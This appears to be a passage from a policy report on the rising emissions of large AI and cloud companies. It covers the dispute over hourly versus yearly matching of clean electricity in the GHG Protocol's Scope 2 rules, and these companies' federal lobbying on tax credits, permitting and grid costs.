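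A change in purchasing explains much of the latest increase in Microsoft's emissions. In *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026), Microsoft president Brad Smith and sustainability chief Melanie Nakagawa write that the company paused its use of certificates bought separately from power because they do not add new plants to the grid. Its Scope 2 emissions rose from roughly 0.3 to 2.6 million tonnes, or from nearly 2% to 13% of its total. That rise accounts for more than half of the 25% increase in the company's total emissions. The 15% rise in its location-based emissions is a better measure of how much its physical footprint grew, and Microsoft deserves credit for choosing to report the higher number.

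### Amazon's clean power and its new goal

In 2019 Amazon set a goal of matching all its electricity use with renewable energy by 2030, and met it seven years early. But its total emissions rose 16% in 2025, from 69.5 to 80.8 million tonnes.

Matching electricity use with clean energy purchases doesn't reduce emissions from delivery fuel or from making servers and concrete. In 2025 Amazon's direct emissions (Scope 1) rose by 2%, those from purchased electricity (Scope 2) by 34%, and those from its supply chain and other indirect sources (Scope 3) by 20%, according to Supply Chain Dive. Applying these rates to the company's totals gives increases of about 10 million tonnes in Scope 3 and about 1 million in Scope 2. Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* (2026) lists data-centre construction, purchased electricity, delivery fuel and more packages among the causes.

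The contracts also make electricity look like a small source of emissions. Under the market-based method, Amazon's Scope 2 emissions are roughly 4 million tonnes, about 5% of its total. Amazon reports 21.8 million tonnes under the location-based method, more than five times as much.

In November 2026 Amazon set a further goal, to cut the emissions from each megawatt-hour of electricity it uses by 65% between 2019 and 2030. This is an intensity goal, which limits emissions per unit and not the total. The total also depends on how much electricity the company uses:

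**electricity emissions = electricity used × emissions per unit**

Suppose a company used 10 TWh in 2019 at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, causing 4.0 million tonnes of emissions. A 65% cut would bring the rate down to 140 grams. The result in 2030 would then depend on growth:

| Electricity use in 2030 | Emissions (million tonnes) | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 TWh | 2.8 | 30% lower |
| 28.6 TWh | 4.0 | none |
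| 35 TWh | 4.9 | over 20% higher |

The company would meet its goal in all three cases, but its emissions would rise if its electricity use grew more than about 2.9-fold, which is realistic for a large AI company. Google's electricity use grew about 3.5-fold between 2019 and 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

Amazon has not disclosed the 2019 starting value for its carbon-intensity goal, so nobody outside the company can yet calculate how demanding the goal is, as Clancy's *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (2026) notes. Eliminating all the electricity emissions in Amazon's market-based total would reduce that total by only about 5%.

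Amazon's emissions per dollar of sales fell by 38% between 2019 and 2025, by Cruz's calculation, but its total emissions rose by 58% because its sales grew about two and a half times.

Chris Roe, Amazon's director of worldwide carbon, defends the goal as a signal of whether electricity is getting cleaner. That is a reasonable use for an intensity measure. If a cloud company takes over work from other companies' inefficient server rooms, its emissions can rise while global emissions fall. But Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute, a research group that has assessed Amazon's strategy twice, calls the company's pledges for future action "very weak" and objects that the new goal requires no reduction in absolute emissions. Kara Hurst, Amazon's sustainability chief, told Semafor that the company's footprint will keep rising for years.

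### Meta reopens its 2030 goal

On 19 November 2026 Meta became the first of the four companies to say publicly that it might move its deadline. Two executives, Rachel Peterson and Blair Swedeen, wrote that Meta was re-evaluating its timelines, including the 2030 date for net zero and its nearer-term intensity targets. They did not say what might replace these goals or when Meta would decide. The company's website still listed the 2030 goal in December.

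Peterson and Swedeen said Meta had expected steady growth and falling clean-energy costs when it set its climate goal. AI then expanded faster than planned, while new clean-power projects waited for permits and grid connections, and low-carbon building materials were slow to reach the market. Meta has contracts for more than 30 GW of clean energy, but less than half of it is producing electricity, according to Harder's *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (2026).

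Meta's supporting targets show why a change is likely. Meta promised not to let its Scope 3 emissions exceed their 2021 level by the end of 2031, but they are now more than double that level. It also promised to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42%. These were only 57,661 tonnes in 2021 by the market-based method, so meeting the target would save about 24,000 tonnes, or 0.2% of the company's 2025 footprint. Meta's electricity emissions, measured by the location-based method, nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024, then grew by almost 38% in 2025.

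The 45% rise in Meta's total for 2025 does not yet include most of the emissions from the gas plants planned for its data centres. Some investors had already warned, in a shareholder proposal described in PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, that the company's energy use was growing faster than its renewable supply.

### AI developers and their landlords

The table of pledges already includes part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's footprints, under the names of the cloud companies that rent them computing power.

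OpenAI's figure for an average query and the permit figures for xAI's gas plant in Southaven do not show either company's yearly emissions. However, the plant alone could emit up to about half as much as Meta's market-based total.

OpenAI's suppliers also include Oracle, which agreed a $300 billion deal to provide it with data-centre capacity. Oracle's emissions rose by 157% or 194% in 2025, depending on the accounting method, the largest increase among the 20 data-centre companies that Bisnow examined.

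Data-centre emissions can also be left out of every company's climate target if the landlord excludes them from its own and the tenant has none. Half of the 14 data-centre developers in Bisnow's survey have targets that exclude the electricity their customers' servers use, which typically accounts for about three-quarters of a site's lifetime emissions. These developers can report progress while emissions from their buildings rise.

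### Chinese companies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, compared technology companies by region in 2026. Those in East Asia and the Pacific used the most electricity but got only 18.5% of it from renewable sources, while those in North America got 68%, according to Eco-Business' *Chinese and US tech firms drive bulk of digital power use*. The East Asia and Pacific figure includes companies from outside China, so it is only a rough guide to how Chinese companies perform.

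Part of the gap reflects the local power supply. Google is one of the world's largest corporate buyers of clean energy, yet by its hourly measure, very little of its power in Asia-Pacific is carbon-free. In the latest reports from two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and the data-centre operator GDS, emissions fell by one accounting method and rose by the other.

### Growth and responsibility

The companies' main defence is that demand for AI grew faster than anyone could build clean power. Google signed agreements for a record 12 GW of clean energy in 2025, but its electricity use rose by 37% that year. Joseph Kava, who used to run Google's data centres, said in May 2026 that the large operators remained committed but would probably miss their 2030 targets because there were too few renewable projects to invest in.

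Brandt argues that Google has shown it can grow without a matching rise in emissions, since its operational emissions fell while its electricity use rose sharply. Google estimates that its footprint would have been five times larger without cleaner power and more efficient hardware and software. That estimate assumes Google would have done the same amount of computing without those measures, but the company is unlikely to have built so much if each task had needed far more electricity.

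The fall in operational emissions also depends on market-based accounting. Meta's figures show little sign that the grids supplying its data centres are getting cleaner. Its location-based electricity emissions grew slightly faster than its electricity use in 2025, so emissions per kilowatt-hour were about 2% higher than the year before.

Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argues that companies share responsibility for the fossil fuels burned to meet the demand they create. They choose where to build, and when they connect to a fossil-heavy grid or install gas turbines, they put faster AI growth ahead of the climate. Clean power is scarce, and the companies cannot fix the queues for grid connections alone, but they decide how quickly to expand, and their net-zero pledges made no exception for unexpectedly fast growth.

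## Why do technology companies disagree about how clean electricity should be counted?

Technology companies disagree partly because each counting rule gives a different value to their existing clean-power contracts. Google has backed a rule that would count clean power only if it is generated in the same hour and on the same grid as the electricity a company uses. Amazon and Meta have argued for crediting companies with the emissions their purchases avoid, wherever the power plants are. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed an hourly rule in October 2025. Most respondents opposed it, and the Protocol is now working on two separate measures for a standard due in late 2028.

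### The present rule and the proposed one

Under market-based accounting, a company can use clean-power certificates to report little or no emissions from its electricity. Under the current guidance, from 2015, certificates should match consumption "as close as possible" in time, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). In practice, companies compare a year's certificates with a year's consumption. The certificates must come from the market where the company uses the electricity, but that market can be as large as the United States.

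The draft rule in the GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation* (2025) would let a large company use a certificate only for electricity it consumed in the hour the certified power was generated. The power plant would also have to be on a grid that could plausibly deliver to the company. A company could buy from a neighbouring grid if power in that hour cost less than 5% more at its own site than at the plant, which would indicate spare transmission capacity.

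For electricity without a matching certificate, the company would use the emission rate of the power in the region that no other customers had claimed. If nobody had calculated that rate, the company would have to use a rate based only on fossil fuels.

The draft would have let companies keep matching by the month or year if they used less than a set amount of electricity in one region, and it suggested 5, 10 or 50 GWh a year as the limit. A constant load of 5.7 MW uses 50 GWh a year, so a large data centre would exceed even the highest limit. Companies without hourly meters could spread their yearly use evenly over every hour of the year, which is nearly accurate for a data centre that runs day and night. The Protocol also considered a "legacy clause" to let existing long-term contracts keep counting.

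### One data centre under three rules

Suppose a data centre has a constant load of 100 MW and uses 876,000 MWh a year. Its owner buys the output of a new 400 MW solar farm that runs at 25% of capacity on average, so it generates the same amount. A typical day might look like this:

| Time of day | Hours | Data centre use (MWh) | Solar output (MWh) | Matched in the same hour (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
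| Night | 12 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Early morning and late afternoon | 4 | 400 | 280 | 280 |
| Middle of the day | 8 | 800 | 2,120 | 800 |
| **Total** | **24** | **2,400** | **2,400** | **1,080** |

The site scores 100% under yearly matching but 45% under hourly matching. Clouds and short winter days would probably lower the hourly score further, while batteries or wind power would raise it.

At 350 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the unmatched 55% would count as about 169,000 tonnes a year. If the company had to use a fossil-only rate of 535 grams, roughly the average for fossil-fuel plants on PJM's grid, the figure would be 258,000 tonnes.

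An avoided-emissions method compares the emissions that the data centre causes with those that the solar farm prevents, using marginal rates for both:

**net emissions = (electricity used × marginal rate at the data centre) − (clean power bought × marginal rate at the plant)**

If the marginal emissions rate at the data centre is 500 g/kWh, the data centre causes 438,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The table uses assumed rates for the power that the solar farm displaces: 500 g/kWh on the same grid, 700 g/kWh on a coal-heavy grid and 100 g/kWh on a grid that often has surplus solar power. All three locations are in one country, so the certificates count under the current rule.

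| Location of the solar farm | Yearly matching (tonnes) | Hourly matching (tonnes) | Avoided-emissions method (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grid as the data centre | 0 | 169,000 | 0 |
| Distant, coal-heavy grid | 0 | 307,000 | −175,000 |
| Distant grid with surplus solar | 0 | 307,000 | 350,000 |

Yearly matching gives the same score in all three places, even though the solar farm displaces seven times as much carbon on the coal-heavy grid as on the one with surplus solar. Hourly matching gives no credit for either distant farm. The avoided-emissions method distinguishes between them, but its results hold only if nobody would have built the solar farm without this buyer. If a developer would have built it anyway, the purchase avoids no emissions and the net figure is 438,000 tonnes in every row.

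### The case for hourly matching

Yearly matching gives companies no reason to care what powers their data centres at night. They can buy the cheapest certificates, often from solar farms that generate at the same time as other solar farms. Under hourly matching, the owner in the example would have to find clean power for the other 55% of its demand. That would reward investment in batteries, geothermal and nuclear power, and in computing that can wait until solar power is available.

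Supporters also consider hourly claims more honest. In the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026), 96% of those who backed the rule said it would better reflect how grids operate and prevent companies from claiming, for example, to use solar power at night. Some noted that hydrogen rules in the United States and the European Union already include hourly matching.

Hourly matching works best with granular certificates, which record the hour when a plant generated the power. Google uses them to track its clean energy and is expanding their use, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026). Respondents pointed to progress on hourly certificates in Australia, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but many registries elsewhere cannot yet issue or trade them on a large scale. The draft would therefore let companies estimate a plant's hourly output from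 its monthly or yearly certificates.

### The case for counting avoided emissions

A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate wherever a power plant emits it. Supporters of the avoided-emissions method therefore want companies to buy clean power where it displaces the most carbon for the money, even if that is far from their own operations. Hourly matching could lead a company to spend heavily on covering its last few hours with clean power in a region that is already fairly clean, when the same money might replace much more coal power elsewhere.

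This is the position of the Emissions First Partnership, a group formed in 2022 whose members have included Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and General Motors. The approach is stricter than yearly matching in one respect, because it gives little credit for a new solar farm on a grid that already has too much solar power at midday.

The main weakness of counting avoided emissions is that nobody can measure them directly. Analysts must estimate which power plants would have run, and which ones developers would have built, if the company had not bought clean electricity. A GHG Protocol presentation to a working group on climate targets listed how to weigh these two effects among its open questions. The method also allows a company to report negative emissions even if its data centre runs on gas power every night.

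In July 2025 the Protocol's Independent Standards Board approved the hourly proposal for consultation and signalled separate work on avoided emissions across all sectors (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Standard Advances*, 2025). The Protocol wants companies to report their emissions inventories separately from estimates of how their purchases changed emissions, because it regards the two as measures of different things.

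### The case for keeping yearly matching

Many opponents of the hourly rule mainly want to keep yearly matching as an option. ACORE (2026), a US trade group for renewable energy, argues that companies should be allowed, but not required, to match by the hour. Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric warned the Protocol in 2026 that tougher rules would slow companies' shift to clean energy.

Opponents of the rule worry that buyers will leave the market. A developer often needs a long-term contract before a bank will finance a wind or solar farm, and a company may not sign one if half the output no longer counts. Among respondents who opposed the rule, 87% feared it would discourage companies from buying clean power, and 86% said it would impose too much cost and paperwork.

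Nine members of the Protocol's working group argue in a dissenting paper published by EKOenergy (2025) that most companies could not comply, especially those with thousands of small sites. This argument is weaker for data-centre operators, which have a few very large sites, steady demand and specialist energy teams. It is stronger for Amazon's shops and warehouses than for its cloud business, although the exemption would cover regions where a company uses little electricity.

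Flexidao, which sells software for tracking hourly energy, helped model how the draft would affect four types of buyer. Most companies would be able to claim less clean power than they do now, according to *GHG Scope 2 changes* (2026), an event listing from CEBA, a group of corporate energy buyers. Their electricity use would not change, but some of their existing certificates would fail the new tests.

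### Where the four companies stand

In 2020, Google set itself a goal of hourly carbon-free power, so it has a commercial interest in a global rule that would reward work it has already begun. But the rule would probably still raise Google's reported emissions, because the company remains well short of its goal.

Amazon and Meta have more to lose from the draft rule. Meta reports almost no market-based electricity emissions, and it could not keep doing so if much of its clean power failed the rule's tests. Clancy notes that Amazon has more than 40 GW of carbon-free capacity, including 14 large projects in India. The Indian projects could earn a large credit under an avoided-emissions method because India burns so much coal, but under the draft rule they would not count towards Amazon's data centres in Virginia.

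Microsoft's position is less clear. In 2021 it set a goal of matching all its electricity use with zero-carbon purchases at all times by 2030, which resembles Google's goal. This goal and its recent pause on buying separate certificates put its approach to buying electricity closer to Google's than to Amazon's or Meta's. Microsoft also has a seat on the working group that drafted the proposal, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 TWG Meeting Minutes* (2025). But none of this shows that it wants to make hourly matching compulsory for everyone.

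### Which rule cuts more emissions?

The best-known evidence for hourly matching comes from Princeton University's ZERO Lab, which models the power plants that developers would build and run at the lowest cost under each rule. Qingyu Xu, Wilson Ricks and colleagues reported in *Joule* in 2024 that neither yearly matching nor choosing projects by their avoided emissions had much long-run effect on a grid's emissions. Hourly matching reduced emissions but cost buyers more.

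The result follows from the model's assumption that competing developers keep building wind and solar farms until another one would be unprofitable. If a company signs a contract for a solar farm, other developers build fewer, and total solar output hardly changes. Hourly matching avoids this because companies that match hourly pay for batteries and round-the-clock plants that the market would not otherwise build.

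Iegor Riepin and Tom Brown of the Technical University of Berlin reached similar conclusions for Europe. In their model, buyers who added batteries to wind and solar could match 90% to 95% of their use hour by hour for only slightly more than the cost of yearly matching. The last few per cent were much more expensive unless long-duration storage or plants such as advanced geothermal were available.

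A 2023 study by the consultancy Tabors Caramanis Rudkevich, *Paths to Carbon Neutrality*, reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated how much carbon each purchase would displace from existing plants and found that choosing projects by that estimate cut emissions more cheaply than hourly matching.

Companies on both sides have helped pay for research that favours their preferred rule, though this does not make the results wrong. Google funded the Berlin research and Princeton's first report on the subject, in 2021, while Meta supported the consultancy's study. Ricks also sits on the Protocol's working group, with representatives of the buyers' group CEBA and of WattTime, a non-profit that promotes avoided-emissions accounting, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 TWG Meeting* (2025).

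The studies differ mainly on whether a company's purchase of clean electricity leads to a new power plant. Princeton's assumption is more realistic where many developers compete and wind and solar are already profitable, as in Texas. The consultancy's approach suits places where projects cannot get financing without a corporate buyer. For most large US data centres, the Princeton assumption seems closer to reality.

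Even so, the Princeton results do not fully support the Protocol's proposed rule, because the model requires buyers to pay for new plants and the draft does not. Under the draft, a data centre could score 100% by buying hourly certificates from a nuclear reactor that has run for 40 years, without cutting any emissions. A few respondents raised this serious objection.

The models also do not establish how many buyers would drop out. If, for example, each megawatt-hour bought cut emissions by 0.4 tonnes under hourly matching and 0.1 tonnes under yearly matching, hourly matching would cut more in total as long as companies reduced their purchases by less than three-quarters.

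Energy Peace Partners' *EPP's AI-based simulation reveals how "Scope 2" changes may affect corporate decision* reports that teams in a simulation game avoided the fewest emissions under the stricter rules. This is weak evidence because the game tested players' choices rather than the response of a power grid. Energy Peace Partners also promotes certificates from projects in poor and conflict-affected countries, and tighter geographic limits would make those certificates less useful to distant buyers.

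### The consultation and the new timetable

The consultation closed on 31 January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Of these respondents, 909 rated the hourly rule from 1 (no support) to 5 (full support):

| Respondents | Number | Support (4–5) | Little or no support (1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% |
| Non-profit organisations | 71 | 49% | 45% |
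| Academics | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| All respondents | 909 | 22% | 70% |

Companies and industry groups made up more than half of the sample, but they do not fully explain the result. Without them, about 36% supported the rule and 56% gave it little or no support. The strongest support came from data and software firms, some of which would sell the tools that companies would need to comply with it.

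Tim Mohin, the Protocol's chief executive, said that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard", according to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*. That may be true of the revision in general, but it is not true of hourly matching as proposed. The Protocol also says the consultation was not a vote and that how often people make a point does not decide the outcome.

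The GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) describes a compromise that the board discussed in July 2026, which involves two measures. One would require clean power from new projects, generated in the same hour and on the same grid as the company's electricity use. The other would keep yearly matching, with broad geographic limits or none. In an informal poll, more than a simple majority of the board supported developing both, but the board has not decided whether companies would have to report both.

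That decision matters more than having two measures. If reporting both figures is optional, the owner of the data centre in the example could publish zero and leave out the 169,000 tonnes. If both are compulsory, investors can compare them, and companies will probably argue instead about which one counts towards a net-zero target.

The GHG Protocol is also merging its corporate rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It had planned to publish the new Scope 2 rules in 2027, but now expects a public consultation on the combined standard in the second quarter of that year and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028. According to Trellis, a draft on avoided emissions should appear alongside the consultation. KPMG advises companies to keep reporting under the current rules until the new standard applies.

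### Why this counts as lobbying on climate policy

The Protocol is a private body run by two non-profits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, but its standards affect what companies must disclose by law. International and European reporting standards refer to them, and disclosure rules are taking effect in places including California, Japan and Singapore. A change in the Protocol's definition of clean electricity can therefore alter legally required disclosures without any legislature voting on it.

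The bodies behind the international and European reporting standards send observers to the Protocol's board meetings. In the United Kingdom, the FRC (2025) circulated a paper on the Scope 2 proposals to the committee that advises on sustainability disclosure. In *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard*, Worland (2026) expects that how responsibility for each tonne of carbon is assigned will shape climate regulation and companies' energy purchases.

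Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute told Clancy that Amazon had used its influence "to advocate for looser emissions accounting rules". Amazon can reply that yearly matching helped finance hundreds of clean-power projects and that it took part in an open consultation. Google has also tried to influence the rules by funding research and promoting its own method. Such lobbying can improve a standard if it brings in evidence, but these companies are helping write the rules that investors and regulators will use to judge them.

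The dispute has also reached the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves companies' climate targets. Minutes from SBTi (2026) describe a draft that would make large electricity users match by the hour and would limit the age of the plants they buy from. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that new SBTi requirements will make major users disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. Technology companies that seek SBTi approval may therefore have to publish hourly figures before the Protocol finishes its own rule.

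## What do AI companies ask of the US federal government on energy and climate?

AI companies mostly ask the US federal government to help them get more electricity sooner. In 2025 their main trade association asked Congress to keep tax credits for clean energy, but Congress cut the credits for wind and solar. Several companies have also pressed for faster permits, which help gas plants as well as clean ones. Google, Microsoft and Amazon mostly support climate policy in their own statements, but all three belong to business groups that lobby against climate rules.

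### What lobbying filings reveal

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, organisations that lobby the federal government must report every three months how much they spent, which subjects and bills they discussed, and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. They do not have to state whether they supported or opposed a bill, so evidence of what they wanted comes from public letters, comments on proposed rules, testimony to Congress and policy papers. Trade associations write many of these for their members, which makes it hard to tell how strongly any one company holds a view.

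The largest technology and AI companies spent more than $100 million on lobbying in 2025, passing that mark for the first time, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The table combines its figures with those in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | 2025 ($ million) | April–June 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 |
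| Amazon | 17.9 | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | nearly 2.0 |
| OpenAI | – | 1.2 |

These totals cover lobbying on every subject, and companies do not break them down. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and AI transparency as well as energy infrastructure. Anthropic's lobbyists focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 (Munis, 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*), but that increase is not evidence that it lobbied more on energy.

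*Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026) reports that more than 200 companies and groups lobbied on data-centre issues between April and June 2026, compared with fewer than 100 in the same months of 2025. They lobbied on electricity bills, grid connections and a proposed national moratorium on new data centres. Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Intel were among them, but electric utilities were some of the most active.

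Energy suppliers and trade associations also lobby. Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells that make electricity from natural gas, spent $330,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, and the issues it raised included meeting demand from data centres, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Its fuel cells release CO2, even though they do not burn the gas. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association whose members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, spent more than $500,000 on lobbying in the same quarter.

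### How InfluenceMap scores the companies

InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank, rates how far companies support or oppose climate policy. Its analysts collect public evidence, such as company websites, replies to government consultations and press reports. They sort it by subject and score each item from −2 (opposition) to +2 (support). They judge each position against what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, finds necessary to limit warming to 1.5°C, and against governments' plans for meeting the Paris Agreement.

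InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* describes four results:

- The organisation score, from 0 to 100, rates the company's own positions. Above 75 means broad support for policy in line with the science, and below 50 means growing opposition.
- The relationship score rates the company's trade associations on the same scale. An association counts for more if the company has a seat on its board.
- The performance band, from A+ to F, combines these two scores.
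- Engagement intensity measures how actively the company lobbies on climate, whichever side it takes. Above 12 is active and above 25 is highly active.

The scores below come from InfluenceMap's *Microsoft*, *Alphabet* and *Amazon* profiles, except Meta's, which come from InfluenceMap's *Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, an undated list of US companies.

| Company | Band | Organisation score | Relationship score | Intensity | Written summary updated |
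|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | B- | 79 | 64 | 30 | April–June 2025 |
| Alphabet | B- | 80 | 61 | 24 | July–September 2024 |
| Amazon | C+ | 69 | 60 | 25 | April–June 2025 |
| Meta | C+ | – | – | 19 | Undated |

Meta still appears on the list as "Facebook", a name the company dropped in 2021, so its rating may be several years old. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not on the list.

Microsoft and Alphabet would rank as broad supporters of climate policy if they were rated only on their own positions, but their trade associations lower their ratings to B-, a combined score of 70 to 75. Both companies belong to the US Chamber of Commerce, which InfluenceMap rates E-, and a Microsoft executive sits on the Chamber's board. Amazon belongs to the Chamber and to the National Association of Manufacturers, which InfluenceMap also rates E-.

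A high score can also be based on little lobbying. InfluenceMap found only limited evidence of recent direct engagement by Amazon, and little by Google in the United States. It found nothing to score from Amazon on carbon taxes or emissions trading, or from Alphabet on emissions trading. On the US list, the oil companies ExxonMobil and Chevron, rated D and D-, have intensities of 50 and 46, higher than those of all four technology companies. But Marathon Petroleum and Valero, rated even lower, have intensities of only 26 and 23, about the same as Alphabet and Amazon.

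InfluenceMap's *Big Tech and Climate Policy* (2021) similarly found that Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft took positive positions on climate policy but concentrated on technical rules that helped them buy renewable power. Climate policy made up an average of 4% of the five companies' reported lobbying of Congress in 2019–20, compared with 38% for large oil companies, according to InfluenceMap's *Big Tech Quiet on Climate Policy*.

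The ratings measure what companies tell governments, so a company does not lose points for powering a data centre with gas. InfluenceMap says it cannot show how much one company affected a particular decision.

### Tax credits for clean energy

The clearest case of AI companies lobbying for clean power came in 2025. The Inflation Reduction Act, the main US climate law of 2022, had let builders of clean power plants choose between a tax credit worth 30% of a project's cost and a credit for each kilowatt-hour produced over ten years. A 100 MW solar farm that cost $120 million could claim $36 million under the first option. If the farm ran at 25% of capacity for 20 years, that credit would equal about $8 per megawatt-hour, ignoring interest.

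Technology companies benefit when developers pass on some of that saving in a power purchase agreement. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft accounted for more than 76% of recent activity in corporate clean-power contracts, according to S&P Global. Data-centre owners may also claim some credits and deductions directly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Benefits for Data Centers* (2025) explains.

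In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have quickly ended the wind and solar tax credits. The following month the Data Center Coalition wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, asking for "thoughtful and targeted changes", according to E&E News' *Tech giants want their say in megabill tax credit fight*. The coalition wanted the Senate to preserve clean-energy tax credits and federal loan funding, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Climate Power's *ICYMI*. It argued mainly that the United States needed the electricity to stay ahead of China in AI.

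President Trump signed the final law on 4 July 2025. Wind and solar farms can now claim the credits only if construction began by 4 July 2026 or they start operating by the end of 2027. Nuclear and geothermal projects, which technology companies also support, kept their credits into the 2030s. The coalition therefore got much of what it wanted for nuclear and geothermal plants, which will mostly open later, but little for wind and solar farms, which developers can build soonest.

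A month later, the coalition asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to keep the existing rules for deciding when a project had begun construction, warning that "any regulatory friction" would make it harder to meet demand from AI, according to Reuters. The Treasury tightened the rules anyway, requiring developers of large wind and solar farms to start significant physical work. Previously, they could qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost.

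Renewable energy companies did most of the lobbying. The American Clean Power Association spent $3.8 million in the second quarter of 2025, slightly more than Google spent on all its federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. The association's spending was more than seven times its total for the previous quarter, according to Axios (2025). The coalition's letters show that the technology companies wanted to keep the credits, but not how hard they lobbied for them.

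### Faster permits

A power plant or transmission line may need federal approval under several environmental laws, and opponents can challenge that approval in court. AI companies want the process to be faster. In its 2023 sustainability report, Amazon called for federal permitting reform to add transmission capacity and help clean up the grid. In an open letter it signed in September 2023, Google asked governments to speed up permits for renewable energy.

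OpenAI has broadened its requests. Its *Economic Blueprint* of January 2025 proposed "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors. In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, it urged the country to build 100 GW of new power capacity every year and did not limit that target to clean sources. The company argued that "electrons are the new oil" and that China had added 429 GW in 2024, while the United States added 51 GW.

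Anthropic also recommended building 50 GW of power for the AI industry by 2027, in a March 2025 submission to the White House. Its July 2025 paper *Build AI in America* asked for faster permits for transmission lines and for geothermal, nuclear and gas plants. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Senate Commerce Committee for faster federal permits.

The administration granted this request selectively. In July 2025, an executive order directed agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and for the gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment that powers them, but not for wind or solar equipment. It also revoked a January 2025 order, issued in President Biden's last week in office, that had required developers of AI data centres on federal land to obtain clean power for them.

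Congress is now considering a wider change. On 19 November 2026 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, as the Associated Press reported in MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The bill would:

- shorten the approval process for power plants, pipelines and transmission lines
- limit court challenges
- change the National Environmental Policy Act, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act
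- make data centres pay for the energy they use

Major groups representing clean-energy developers and the oil and gas industry support the bill. Jen Duggan, who directs the Environmental Integrity Project, said any benefit to renewables would be smaller than the likely increase in pollution from fossil fuels. Opponents also fear that the bill would lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land (Lavelle, 2026, *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*).

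Both sides have a reasonable case. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries make up most of the capacity waiting to connect to US grids, and they often need new transmission lines. But the bill would also help pipelines that supply gas plants at data centres, and the federal government has been approving fossil-fuel projects more readily than wind and solar. The effect on emissions therefore depends heavily on which projects officials approve first.

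The companies' earlier requests for faster permits do not show that they support every part of this bill. Their ally the American Conservation Coalition, a Republican environmental group, has backed the bill's reforms while working with AI and gas companies to promote data centres, as Green (2026) reports in *How a Republican Conservation Group Became a Data Center Booster*.

The bill still has to pass the House, which approved a narrower version in 2025. It may struggle there because the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, opposes the Senate bill as written (Henderson 2026, *Senate Advances Permitting Reform Bill In 73 To 25 Vote*).

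### Grid connections and who pays for them

Connecting a large data centre can require new power lines, substations and power plants. Utilities usually recover these costs from all their customers. If a utility spent $600 million on upgrades for one site and recovered the money from a million households over 20 years, each would pay $30 a year, before interest and the utility's profit. If the data centre closed after five years, households would still owe $450 million for equipment that might have no other use.

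In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider national rules for connecting customers with demand above 20 MW. His proposal included faster connections for sites that agree to use less power when the grid is short. FERC was still considering the rules in July 2026.

The companies accept that they should pay more. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to keep its data centres from raising household electricity prices, and Anthropic made a similar promise in February. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed President Trump's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge to cover their data centres' energy costs. Hundreds of other companies had joined them by July.

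Binding rules have drawn more lobbying. According to Cama, about three dozen organisations reported lobbying on the Ratepayer Protection Act, including Meta, Google and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities. The filings do not show which side they took. A House committee has advanced legislation that would tell state regulators to consider making data centres pay for new generation, but would leave the decision to the states. The Senate's permitting bill would require data centres to pay.

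The companies are more resistant to rules that could interrupt their power supply. In August 2025 the grid operator PJM proposed a rule that would let it make some new data centres reduce demand before other customers during a shortage. The Data Center Coalition objected that the compulsory rule would discriminate against its members. PJM dropped the compulsory version that autumn but returned to a similar idea in 2026.

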